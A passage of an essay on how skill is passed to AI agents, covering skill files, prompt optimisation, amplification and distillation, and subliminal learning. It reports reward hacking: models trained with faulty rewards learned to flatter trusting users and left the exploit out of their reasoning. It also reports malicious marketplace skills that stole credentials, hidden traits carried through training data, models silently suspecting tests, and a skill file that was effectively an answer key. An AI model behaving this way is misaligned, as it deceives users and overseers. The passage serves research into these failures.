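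The agent rereads the demonstrations at every step, so each additional full solution adds about 100,000 tokens over a task. Gupta and colleagues found a method that uses fewer tokens and is closer to coaching. After each step, the system takes the agent's latest written thought, finds a similar thought in the stored solutions, and shows the agent only the few steps around it. The system removes this snippet after one use. Charles's teacher also chose her help based on what he had just said, but she could make up new hints.

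### Choosing examples or rewriting instructions

Engineers now often use prompt optimisation, in which a program writes and tests many versions of a prompt and keeps the ones that score best. Researchers have disagreed about whether the program should focus on the examples or the instructions.

In *Teach Better or Show Smarter?* (2024), Xingchen Wan and colleagues compared choosing better examples for a model's prompt with refining the instructions. They took the examples from problems the model had already answered correctly. Choosing them well tended to help more than refining the instructions, and even a random search through possible selections could beat the more elaborate instruction optimisers of the time, though optimising both examples and instructions worked best.

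A year later, Lakshya Agrawal and colleagues reported results that favoured instructions, using a method called GEPA. It runs the system, then has a model read the record of the run, explain the failures and rewrite the instructions to address them. Instructions improved this way outperformed prompts from a leading optimiser that tuned instructions and examples together.

The two results can be reconciled. Many earlier optimisers evaluated a new wording mainly by its score, which shows that a prompt is bad but not what is wrong with it. GEPA's model reads the failed attempts, so it can write about specific problems. Models had also become better at following long instructions. Wan's examples were successful attempts that the program had already checked, so both methods owed much of their success to trying the task and seeing the result.

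### Skill files

A skill file gives an agent written instructions for a particular kind of task. The instructions are usually a page or two long, and may come with scripts, reference material or worked examples. The agent at first sees only the file's name and a short description, and uses these to decide whether to open it. The description therefore serves the same purpose as Gick and Holyoak's hint, and if it is badly worded, the agent may not open the file even when the instructions are good.

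*SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a skill by when it applies, what to do, when to stop, and how to call it. A worked example usually omits when the skill applies, which Zhu, Lee and Simon's students spent most of their effort working out. In this respect, a good skill file is closer to apprenticeship than a printed solution is. Its author can write down the warnings an expert would give at the bench, but can't respond to what the learner has just done.

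*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such files help on a collection of practical jobs, such as analysing river flow, comparing investment funds' filings and repairing software. Human contributors supplied the skill files, which had to cover a class of problems without revealing the answer to any of them. The agent passed a task only if its result satisfied all the automatic tests.

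In the 87-task version of the benchmark, Li and colleagues tested 18 combinations of a model and a harness, the program that connects a model to its tools and files. Human-curated skill files raised the average pass rate by 16.6 percentage points, from 33.9% to 50.5%. The gain was smallest for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite (4.1 points) and largest for GLM 5.1 (25.7 points), both in the OpenHands harness.

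One task was to find which river stations were at risk of flooding. Without an instruction file, agents used simple thresholds or fitted the wrong statistical distribution, and passed 1.9% of the time. The file named the distribution that the US Geological Survey uses and gave the exact function calls, and the pass rate rose to 68.5%. The method was quite possibly in the models' training data, in which case the file worked partly as a reminder.

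The average gain somewhat overstates how much skill files help, because Li and colleagues rejected candidate tasks on which the files made no measurable difference and chose files from the top quarter by quality. Even so, agents did worse with the files on 13 of the 87 tasks. The files in these cases tended to prescribe one demanding method, with no guidance on when a simpler one would be enough.

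More text did not help either. Tasks with one to three files gained 18 or 19 points, while tasks with four or more gained about 10. The five tasks with the longest documentation gained less than one point, but that is a very small sample, and those tasks may have been unsuitable for other reasons.

Skill files also bring back the security problem that led Christiano to propose such short messages. Li and colleagues found that the median instruction file is about 4.8 kilobytes. At one bit per letter, that is nearly 50 times the limit he already considered unsafe. Jiang and colleagues describe a campaign in which attackers placed nearly 1,200 malicious skills in a major marketplace and stole passwords and cryptocurrency wallets from people whose agents used them.

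### When the model writes its own file

If models could write these files themselves, nobody would need to find an expert for every task, but the early evidence was discouraging. Jiang and colleagues report that in the February 2026 version of SkillsBench, human-curated files raised pass rates by 16.2 points on average, while files that models had written for themselves lowered them by 1.3.

The 87-task version included a stricter test. One session of a model studied the task and wrote skill files, but was told not to solve the task directly. A fresh session, which saw none of the first session's reasoning, then attempted the task with those files. All three combinations of model and agent did worse than with no files. Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code lost 8.1 points, GPT-5.5 in Codex lost 11.3, and Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI lost 11.5.

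This arrangement resembles Mathews's experiment, in which trainees dictated instructions to partners. But the trainees had practised for weeks with feedback, and their partners did better than chance. The model writing the file had instructions not to solve the task, so it had little opportunity to test its advice. The file probably contained mostly the model's existing assumptions about such tasks, and the fresh session, a copy of the same model, presumably started with much the same assumptions.

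Li and colleagues examined some of the runs to see what had gone wrong. In 10 of 12 runs from Codex and Gemini CLI, the solver never opened or mentioned the files, so the quality of the writing can't have affected those runs. In one Claude Code run, the writer used up the attempt before the solver had produced anything.

Files that the solver did use could mislead it. For a task about a scanned 3D object, the model had written that the measurements were in millimetres and supplied a script to convert them. The solver ran the script without checking the units, and its answer for the object's mass was wrong by a factor of a thousand. The human-curated file warned against that assumption. The benchmark's maintainers later changed the test to also accept the millimetre reading, so the task may have been ambiguous. But nothing in the model-written file showed that the unit was a guess.

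In the clearest success among the runs examined, the writer had listed the faulty components of one program and the items that the tests would check. This amounted to an answer key, so the success was not really a transfer of skill.

### Whole tasks or parts, notes or code

An agent that writes its file after attempting a task has more information to use, but it still has to decide how much of the task one file should cover and whether to write instructions or a program. *Break It Down, Pass It On* (Feng, Bijoy and colleagues, 2026) compared these choices using 11 models and three benchmarks: AppWorld, a set of office jobs and a set of data-analysis problems.

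Each agent worked through a series of tasks, saving one skill per task or per subtask as either a text note or a Python function. Before later tasks or subtasks, the system retrieved the five skills whose descriptions matched best. Average success was as follows.

| Skills cover | No saved skills | Text notes | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| A whole task | 22.1% | 20.9% | 18.0% |
| One subtask | 24.8% | 26.7% | 25.3% |

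Skills from whole tasks lowered the agents' scores by 1.2 points for notes and 4.1 for code, while skills from subtasks raised them slightly, by 1.9 points for notes and 0.5 for code. The subtask agents also planned their work differently, so Feng and colleagues gave the subtask skills to the whole-task agents. The whole-task agents did better with these skills than with their own on every benchmark.

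The results behind these averages are very uneven. When GPT-OSS-120B used code from whole tasks, its score fell from 27.3% to 1.0% on AppWorld and from 32.3% to 5.0% on the office jobs. This one model accounts for nearly half of the average loss from whole-task code, but the others still lost about 2.4 points on average.

A record of a whole task mixes steps that will come up again with details that won't. To measure this, Feng and colleagues gave each skill a score:

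utility = specificity × abstractness

Specificity is high if the skill closely matches at least one real task, and abstractness is high if it is about equally relevant to many of them. Both run from 0 to 1, and utility is their product. A skill that scores 0.9 on one and 0.3 on the other has a utility of 0.27, while one that scores 0.7 on both has 0.49. Agents succeeded more often on tasks for which they retrieved higher-utility skills. Feng and colleagues also split a library in half by utility and reran the tasks with each half. The high-utility half gave better results, so the link is probably causal.

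Code did much better in *SkillCraft* (Chen, Gai and colleagues, 2026), where agents could save a successful series of tool calls as a function and reuse it. GPT-5.2 solved 114 of 126 tasks with saved functions and 109 without them, and used 79% fewer tokens on average with them.

Two differences probably explain why code helped here. The tasks were designed to repeat, for example by asking for the same analysis of five software projects, so one function could replace a lot of identical work. The system also tested each function before saving it, and rejected any that failed to run or returned mostly blanks, zeros or "unknown". Feng's agents, by contrast, saved skills from failed tasks as well as successful ones, and their system removed a function only if it failed to load or duplicated another. A faulty function repeats its mistake every time it runs, whereas a model reading a note may notice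 that the advice doesn't fit.

Chen and colleagues also found that functions built from other saved functions were often unreliable, because an error in a saved function spread to everything that used it. A tree of short-lived workers that passes procedures upwards would need checks for the same problem.

### From a strong model to a weak one

Companies often write skill files with the best available model and then use them with a cheaper one. *Skill Transfer* (Lan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight combinations of a weaker model and a benchmark. In six of them, the weaker model did worse with the original file than with no file. On questions about US Treasury documents, for example, gpt-4.1-mini scored 17.1% without the file and 8.6% with it.

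Lan and colleagues think the strong model was filling gaps in the file. On spreadsheet tasks, gpt-5.4 inspected the workbook before editing it and checked the result afterwards, though the file didn't spell out these steps. In one case, gpt-4.1-mini stopped once the workbook had recalculated without errors, without reopening it to check the cells it had changed. The checking was tacit in roughly Harry Collins's relational sense. Somebody could have written it down, but a capable reader checked anyway, so nobody noticed that the instruction was missing.

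To find such gaps, Lan and colleagues had a model break down each run into labelled steps and line up the strong model's steps with the weak one's. A step with no partner costs 1, and two steps with the same general purpose but a different technique cost 0.5. The difference between the runs is then

G = cost of the cheapest alignment / total number of steps in both runs

If the strong model activates the skill, reads the workbook, edits it, saves it and checks it, while the weak one does everything except the check, then G = 1/(5 + 4), or about 0.11. A second model lists the gaps that matter, a third edits the file to close them, and the weak model tries again. After up to six rounds, the system keeps the version that scored best on a separate set of tasks.

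The revised files beat the original in all eight combinations. On SpreadsheetBench, a benchmark of real spreadsheet requests, gpt-4.1-mini passed 15.5% of tasks with no file, 25.5% with the original and 48.5% with the revision. The revisions also helped gpt-5.4, whose pass rate rose from 67.5% with the original file to between 76.5% and 81.3%. With the original, gpt-5.4 had apparently been supplying the missing steps usually, but not always.

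Much of the improvement elsewhere came from undoing the harm the original file had caused. In five of the eight combinations, the revised file was no more than six points better than having no file. On the Treasury questions, gpt-4.1-mini got only one more question right out of 70 with the revised file than with no file. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that a file can restore a missing step but is unlikely to help a model that can't carry out that step.

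The values of G support that limit. The original spreadsheet file brought gpt-5.4-mini's steps much closer to the strong model's (G fell from 0.227 to 0.111), but its pass rate dropped from 48.0% to 39.5%.

### What feedback adds to writing

Lan's method needs a stronger model to copy. *SKILLAXE* (Gautam, Radhakrishna and Gulwani, 2026) tried to improve skill files without a stronger model, test results or correct answers. An agent runs with and without a skill file, and a model compares the two results. The model judges whether the file helped, whether its description would match it to the right tasks, whether the agent followed its rules, and whether it covered the reasonable ways to do the job.

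When an agent breaks a rule, the system tries to work out whether the agent or the rule caused the error. Suppose a rule in a file calls for a yellow background for assumptions in a spreadsheet, and the agent picks a paler yellow than the author wanted. The rule was vague, so the system adds the code for the exact shade. If the rule had already included the code, the system would attribute the error to the agent and leave the rule unchanged.

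With Claude Opus 4.5 on 77 SkillsBench tasks, one round of revision raised the pass rate from 32.5% to 41.6%. The whole gain over having no file came from agents producing a gradable result more often. The share of those results that were correct was 57.1% both with and without the file. Comparing runs had evidently shown the system where agents got stuck.

An optimiser that can also see test results does better still. *Skill∞* (Tao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) starts from a template with no useful guidance and has a model improve it through repeated trials. The model reads the record of an attempt, identifies why it failed, edits the file and tests the new version. A separate reviewer without access to the model's reasoning rejects edits that change nothing of substance or that the agent never loads.

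The procedure for improving skill files is itself a skill file, and the model improves that too. One change it made was to count a fault as fixed only when the agent made progress on it in a new attempt, not merely because the revised file mentioned it.

In October 2026, Tao and colleagues reported a pass rate of 60.7% on 83 SkillsBench tasks with GPT-6 Luna in Codex, compared with 56.4% for the human-curated files. Without the improvements to the procedure itself, the pass rate was 55.9%.

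| Study | Tasks | Model | No file | Model-written, no revision | Revised after feedback | Human-curated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 87 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | – | 61.2% |
| Li and colleagues | 87 | GPT-5.5 (Codex) | 46.8% | 35.5% | – | 66.5% |
| Li and colleagues | 87 | Gemini 3.1 Pro (Gemini CLI) | 36.0% | 24.5% | – | 60.8% |
| Gautam and colleagues | 77 | Claude Opus 4.5 | – | 32.5% | 41.6% | – |
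| Tao and colleagues | 83 | GPT-6 Luna (Codex) | 45.5% | 42.9% | 60.7% | 56.4% |

The studies used different tasks and scoring, so only results within the same row can be safely compared. For example, Tao and colleagues counted an attempt as passed if it earned any positive reward, while Li and colleagues required it to satisfy every test.

The comparison with human-curated files also favoured the optimiser, which could tailor each file to one task, while the human contributors had to write for a whole class of problems. Most of the optimised files' lead came from five mathematics tasks, on which they reached 92% and the human-curated files 40%. On the other 78 tasks, the difference was only about one point. The gain over unrevised files is much larger, at nearly 18 points, and is the stronger evidence that trying a file out and correcting it matters more than who writes it.

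The files were better when the optimiser could test more versions. On a selection of tasks where optimisation had already helped, the pass rate was 12.5% with no file, 47.5% when the optimiser could test one new version and 82.5% when it could test eight. The optimiser gets the practice and correction, but a fresh instance that has no memory of the mistakes later does the job, using a page of tested advice.

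Human-curated files still did better in cybersecurity (68.6% against 51.4%), natural science (67.1% against 57.1%) and finance (37.8% against 26.7%). Each of these fields has 14 tasks or fewer, so the differences are uncertain. A plausible reason for them is that people who work in a field can write down conventions and reporting rules that the agent has never come across. A failed test shows an optimiser that something is wrong, and the record of the attempt often shows where, but neither will reveal such a convention or rule.

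## Training a model on answers as a way to pass on skill

A new model instance has to read its skill file for every task, and it gets only what somebody managed to write there. Training changes the model's weights, so every later instance already has whatever the training added. In Ought's plan, this step is called distillation and follows each round of amplification.

### Two rounds with a doctor and a library

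Paul Christiano's name for the full cycle is iterated amplification. It involves a person, H, and a model, A(0), which starts by imitating H. Each round then applies

A(n+1) = Distill(Amplify(H, A(n)))

In amplification and distillation, a person, H, answers questions with the help of many copies of the current model, and a new model is then trained on those answers. *Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, a critical post that describes the cycle this way, points out that it always includes a person.

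Suppose H is a doctor who wants to know which stored skin case is most like a new patient's.

1. H looks at many pairs of stored cases and picks the one closer to a new case. A model trained on these choices becomes A(0), which can choose between two.
2. In round 1, H takes four stored cases, gives two to one copy of A(0) and two to another, and gives the two winners to a third copy. After doing this for many patients, H trains A(1) on the questions and final answers. A(1) picks the closest of four cases in one step.
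3. In round 2, H deals 16 stored cases to four copies of A(1) and gives the four winners to a fifth. A model trained on the results, A(2), picks the closest of 16 in one step.

A(2) replaces 15 pairwise comparisons. Each round squares the number of cases, so A(3) would handle 256 and A(4) 65,536, more than the 50,000 patterns usually credited to a chess master. A(4) could hardly process that many cases for every question. But if the library of cases never changed, training could store much of it in the weights, and each question would need to contain only the new case.

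*Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, a summary of Christiano's plan, compares it to AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. AlphaGo Zero's network suggests moves, and a search uses those suggestions to look ahead and find better ones. The network is then trained to predict the moves the search chose, which makes the next search better. The comparison makes the plan look a little stronger than it is, because every game of Go ends in a win or a loss that shows whether the program is improving, while the doctor's tree has no such result to learn from.

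Mistakes also carry over. If A(0) picks the closer of two cases 95% of the time and each new model copies its tree exactly, A(1) finds the best match 90% of the time, A(2) 81% and A(3) 66%. Training may do somewhat better than exact copying, because random slips in the answers tend to cancel out, but the new model will still learn any mistake that the copies make consistently.

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) tested the cycle on algorithmic problems and found that it could learn complex behaviour efficiently. Those problems suit the method because a programmer can specify exactly how to split them. The result is good evidence that the cycle can work, but it provides little evidence about skills that nobody knows how to split.

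### What training picks up that nobody wrote

Suppose the doctor relies more on the edge of a rash than on its colour, without realising it. None of the doctor's answers mentions this, but over 10,000 answers, the cases the doctor chooses will match the new ones on edges more often than on colour. Training will adjust the model until its choices show the same preference. A student learning from labelled X-rays learns how much weight to give each feature in much the same way, except that the model's labels come from the doctor's judgement.

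Training on answers can therefore pass on how much to trust each cue, which Mathews's trainees left out of their instructions. In this plan, the model is the apprentice and the bounded workers are its teachers. Training also helps with time, the part of apprenticeship that is hardest to divide among short-lived workers, because the model's weights keep changing with every answer even though each worker leaves after fifteen minutes.

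Training on answers can pass on only knowledge that affected those answers. In Ought's film experiment, limits on how much each judge could read meant that no judge saw the whole paragraph about Ruth, so the impression it makes on a reader could not affect their ratings. A model trained on those ratings would not have learned about that impression either.

### Faster answers and new knowledge

The doctor could also train a model on 100,000 photographs of rashes labelled with biopsy results. Like distillation, this adjusts the model's weights to match a set of answers. Distilling the tree's answers mainly adds speed, because H could have worked out the same answers with enough time and copies, and kept a record of each step. A model trained on biopsy results may instead learn from signs that no doctor has noticed, and there is no record of how to use them.

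Christiano and Wei Dai disagree about how much of a skill such as translation workers can recover when each sees only a few words. How far a system can get without training of the second kind depends partly on the answer. Distillation can't settle the question, because it trains a model on whatever answers the tree produces.

Christiano and Dai also differ over how safe the cycle is. The argument for its safety is inductive. If copies of A(n) are trustworthy, then so is a person working with them, and so is a model trained to match that person. Dai questioned this step. A commenter on *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* shares Dai's doubts when H and the copies only score the new model's answers, because the model may then learn to produce answers that merely look good. The commenter thinks the cycle is safe if the new model instead imitates the answers that H and the copies give. However,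 Stuhlmüller later said that a competitive system would probably need to learn from rewards.

By 2020, Christiano thought one of the largest conceptual problems left for amplification was that a model can have knowledge its overseer can't access. He proposed a way to learn from outside data while keeping the result readable.

### Searching for guidelines that people can use

Beth Barnes explained a simplified version of the proposal in 2021, in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*. In her example, every husky in a set of labelled dog photographs is standing on snow. The task is to label a second set, in which some huskies are on grass, but the people available to label more photographs don't know the breeds.

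A network trained on the first set may learn that a picture with many white pixels in the bottom half shows a husky. That rule works perfectly until a husky walks on grass. Imitative generalisation does not train a network to go straight from photograph to breed. It searches for a text, z, that tells people how to label the photographs, and picks the text with the highest value of

log P(z) + Σ log P(y | x, z)

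P(z) is how plausible a person finds the guidelines before seeing the data. P(y | x, z) is the probability that a person who follows them gives the correct label y to photograph x, and the sum runs over all the labelled photographs. Asking a person every time would take too long, so models learn to predict both judgements. Once the search has found the best guidelines, people use them to label a sample of the second set, and a final model learns from those labels. Because people have already worked out how the guidelines apply to grass, the final model does not have to extend a rule learned on snow.

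Suppose people think "a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf" has a one in 100 chance of being right, and the rule about white pixels has a one in a million chance. With logarithms to base 10, the husky description starts four points ahead, so it has the higher total score if both texts fit the data equally well.

But the sensible text also has to be easy to apply. Suppose people using it give the right label a probability of 80% for each husky, because they sometimes think of other wolf-like dogs, while people using the snow rule give it 90%. The sensible text then loses about 0.05 points to the snow rule per photograph, and is behind after 79 photographs of huskies. A person's sense of what is plausible can decide between texts that score almost equally, but with a large amount of data it can't make up for guidelines that describe the breed badly.

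Biederman and Shiffrar's chick-sexing sheet is a good example of what such a search is meant to find. The melanoma checklist helped beginners much less, which suggests that for some skills the best available text may not be very good.

Barnes similarly says that explaining how to recognise a dog breed is probably much harder than showing somebody a few examples, so she suggests adding diagrams to the text. She is less sure what would help with a subject such as protein folding, where people have no natural ability to build on. Searching through long texts is also hard, because there is no equivalent of the small adjustments that improve a network's weights. A text containing everything a vision network has learned would be far too long to read. Barnes hopes that amplification, or a debate between models, could help a person find the relevant parts.

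She also considers replacing the text with a network whose parts carry labels, such as "this unit detects dog ears". A blind person could classify a photograph using the units that detect floppy ears, tails and fluffy coats, without working through the pixels. But a label could be wrong. Calling the snow detector a husky detector would fit the first set of photographs just as well, so a person has to notice that a husky detector should not depend on snow.

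Christiano raised another difficulty, which may be the most serious for passing on skill. Even if the search succeeds, a person who has read good notes will make the final judgements, and these would not match the judgements of somebody who had spent years practising on the data. His answer was to let the notes grow into a library that amplification or debate would help people use, but that depends on being able to divide the work of using the library.

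### Training a prompt into the weights

Developers can also train written guidelines into a model's weights after somebody has checked them. In context distillation, also called prompt distillation, the teacher is a model with a prompt, and the student is the same model without it. The teacher answers many questions, and the student is trained to give similar answers. For example, a company could train a model on the answers it gives with a skill file in its prompt, and then stop paying for the model to process the file on every task.

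Training a model with rewards is similar, except that nobody writes the guidelines first. Biddulph and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible*, compared this with GEPA, the optimiser that rewrites instructions after reading failed attempts. They deliberately used faulty reward schemes to see whether people could find out what the model had learned. In one setting, simulated users described mistaken beliefs, and the model earned rewards for agreeing with users who had trusted AI advice in the past.

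GEPA's prompt included the trick as an explicit instruction to look through the model's notes on the user for signs of trust or doubt, then confirm or reject the belief accordingly. Models that learned to exploit the rewards through their weights were less likely to mention the exploit in their written reasoning. The researchers could also delete the bad advice from the prompt and keep most of the useful part. A commenter suggested then training the cleaned prompt into the weights, which would combine a readable lesson with a fast model.

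In two of the three settings, however, no prompt earned as much reward as training the weights did. Biddulph and colleagues suggest that some strategies may be hard to express in words, but they think better optimisers could close part of the gap. Showing GEPA examples of the trained model's behaviour already helped. Even with the bad advice deleted, leftover phrases sometimes still led the model to cheat, though less often.

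### Traits that travel in lists of numbers

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues found that training a model on answers can also pass on traits that a reader would never find in the answers. They called this subliminal learning. In their best-known experiment, a model instructed to love owls continued lists of numbers. A student model trained only on those numbers then tended to name the owl as its favourite animal.

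In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), Nief, Fu and colleagues repeated the experiment with several animals. For instance, they told the teacher model that it loved wolves and asked it to continue sequences such as 378, 232, 489, 550. They discarded every reply that contained anything except correctly formatted numbers, which left 10,000 replies. They then trained a copy of the original model on these, without the instruction about wolves, and asked it 50 questions about its preferences, 100 times each.

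The share of Qwen2.5-7B's answers containing the word "wolf" rose from 8.9% before training to 50.4% after. The result depended heavily on the system prompt, a short text at the start of a conversation used to tell the model what it is. Changing the prompt to call the model ChatGPT made a large difference.

| System prompt in training | System prompt in the test | Highest share of answers with "wolf" |
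|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | 50.4% |
| Qwen | none | 13.1% |
| Qwen | ChatGPT | 19.9% |
| ChatGPT | ChatGPT | 97.9% |
| ChatGPT | Qwen | 1.0% |

The effect also depended on the training method. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. The transfer was weak if this addition was too small or too large, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights. They conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile side effect of LoRA. That seems right for the open models they tested, but Cloud and colleagues got their most consistent results through OpenAI's training service, and OpenAI does not disclose the method it uses.

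A model can learn to love wolves from numbers written by another model that loves them, and *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to how models represent preferences. Blank and colleagues found that telling a model to love an animal acts much like pushing its internal activity in one direction. The push makes the model talk about the animal and slightly changes which digits it chooses. If a student model trained on those digits starts as the same model, it can match them by learning the same push, which also gives it the preference. When the researchers cancelled the student's change in that direction, more than half of the learned preference disappeared.

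This also explains why the teacher and student usually have to share a base model, the trained model that both started from. A different model represents animals differently, so the change that would make the teacher's digits more likely doesn't produce the same preference. However, more recent work has found transfer between different models when the training questions cover a wide range of subjects.

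Iterated amplification meets the usual condition for subliminal learning if every round trains a new copy of the same base model. A trait of A(n) could then reach A(n+1) even though the doctor had read and approved every answer. Nobody seems to have tested this, and the doctor's contributions to the answers might weaken the effect. Still, reading the answers is an incomplete check. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that hidden traits have survived even when researchers faithfully paraphrased the training text, so removing suspicious content may not be enough.

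A better check is to search for the instruction behind the data. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, point out that subliminal learning from a prompted teacher is a case of prompt distillation on unrelated questions. Suppose the teacher used prompt s\*. If we give the original model another prompt, s, its average error in predicting the teacher's answers is

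L(s) = H + D(s)

H is the unpredictability of the teacher's own answers, which no prompt can reduce. D(s) measures how far the answers under prompt s differ from those under the original prompt, s\*. It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise, so no prompt can predict the teacher's answers better than s\*. With enough data, it is possible to identify a prompt even from lists of numbers it produced.

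Finding that prompt is still difficult because there are so many possible texts. Hu and colleagues developed a method that first fits a string of numbers that works like a prompt but nobody can read, then asks the model to repeat its prompt in words. The method builds the text sentence by sentence, keeping the sentences that best predict the data. The resulting text named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs. The best of the other methods they tried did so 7 times, and most never did.

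The method sometimes found the trait in data from which the student had learned nothing, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to screen training data before using it. But it was recovering a few sentences about an animal that already existed as text. There may be no short text to find for a radiologist's judgement, which was never written down.

### From the weights back to people

Examples may work better than text for getting tacit knowledge out of a model. Lisa Schut and colleagues tested this with AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero that taught itself chess as well as Go. They looked for patterns in the network's internal activity that might represent chess concepts. They kept the concepts that were unusual in human play and that another network could learn from examples, then chose positions in which each concept determined the best move.

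Four leading grandmasters first tried to solve some of these positions, then studied AlphaZero's moves in them, and finally tried new positions that used the same concepts. All four did better on the new positions than they had at the start, without anyone having to name the concepts or turn them into rules.

The study had only four pupils and no comparison group, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the chosen examples, since practice alone might have helped. The pupils were also grandmasters, about as well prepared as any human could be. A grandmaster already knows thousands of related patterns and can use them to guess the purpose of a surprising move, whereas a beginner would probably learn very little from the same position.

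Other researchers translate a model's internal activity into words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a model together. One copy turns a snapshot of internal activity into a description, and the other tries to rebuild the snapshot from the description alone. The second copy is in much the same position as Mathews's partners, who had to do the task from dictated instructions. The more accurately it rebuilds the snapshot, the more the description must have conveyed.

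Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, its researchers used these descriptions to find cases where the model apparently believed it was being tested but did not say so. The training rewards only accurate reconstruction, so a description can be wrong even when the reconstruction is good. The researchers therefore checked their findings with other methods.

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that translating a model's internal activity into text is proving tractable, while fully explaining how a model works has proved difficult. Anthropic already bases some of its monitoring on such tools, but does not consider them reliable enough to be its main defence. Lindsey writes that they have become more urgent because newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this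 way.

### How much inspection is left

Silent reasoning weakens one of the main arguments for factored cognition, which was that people could inspect every step. If the workers are language models, people can read the messages between them, but each worker may do a good deal of reasoning that it doesn't write down. A tree of models is easier to inspect than a single model that answers at once, but not as easy as Ought's plan suggests.

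Distillation also removes the steps between the question and the answer. When the model has learned only from a tree, people can recover some of their ability to inspect its work by running the tree again on a sample of questions and comparing its answers with the model's. This works well for common errors. If the model gets one question in 100 wrong, checking 1,000 questions will almost certainly reveal an error. If it gets one in 10,000 wrong, the same check has only about a 10% chance of finding an error, and raising that chance to 95% would take about 30,000 questions.

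A model trained on biopsies has no tree to rerun. People can test its diagnoses against new biopsies, just as they judge an experienced doctor, and this may be enough for a narrow task with clear results. Such testing is much less satisfactory when the results take years to arrive or when the model could influence how people measure them. In those cases, a slower system that can use only what people can write down may be the better choice despite its lower accuracy.
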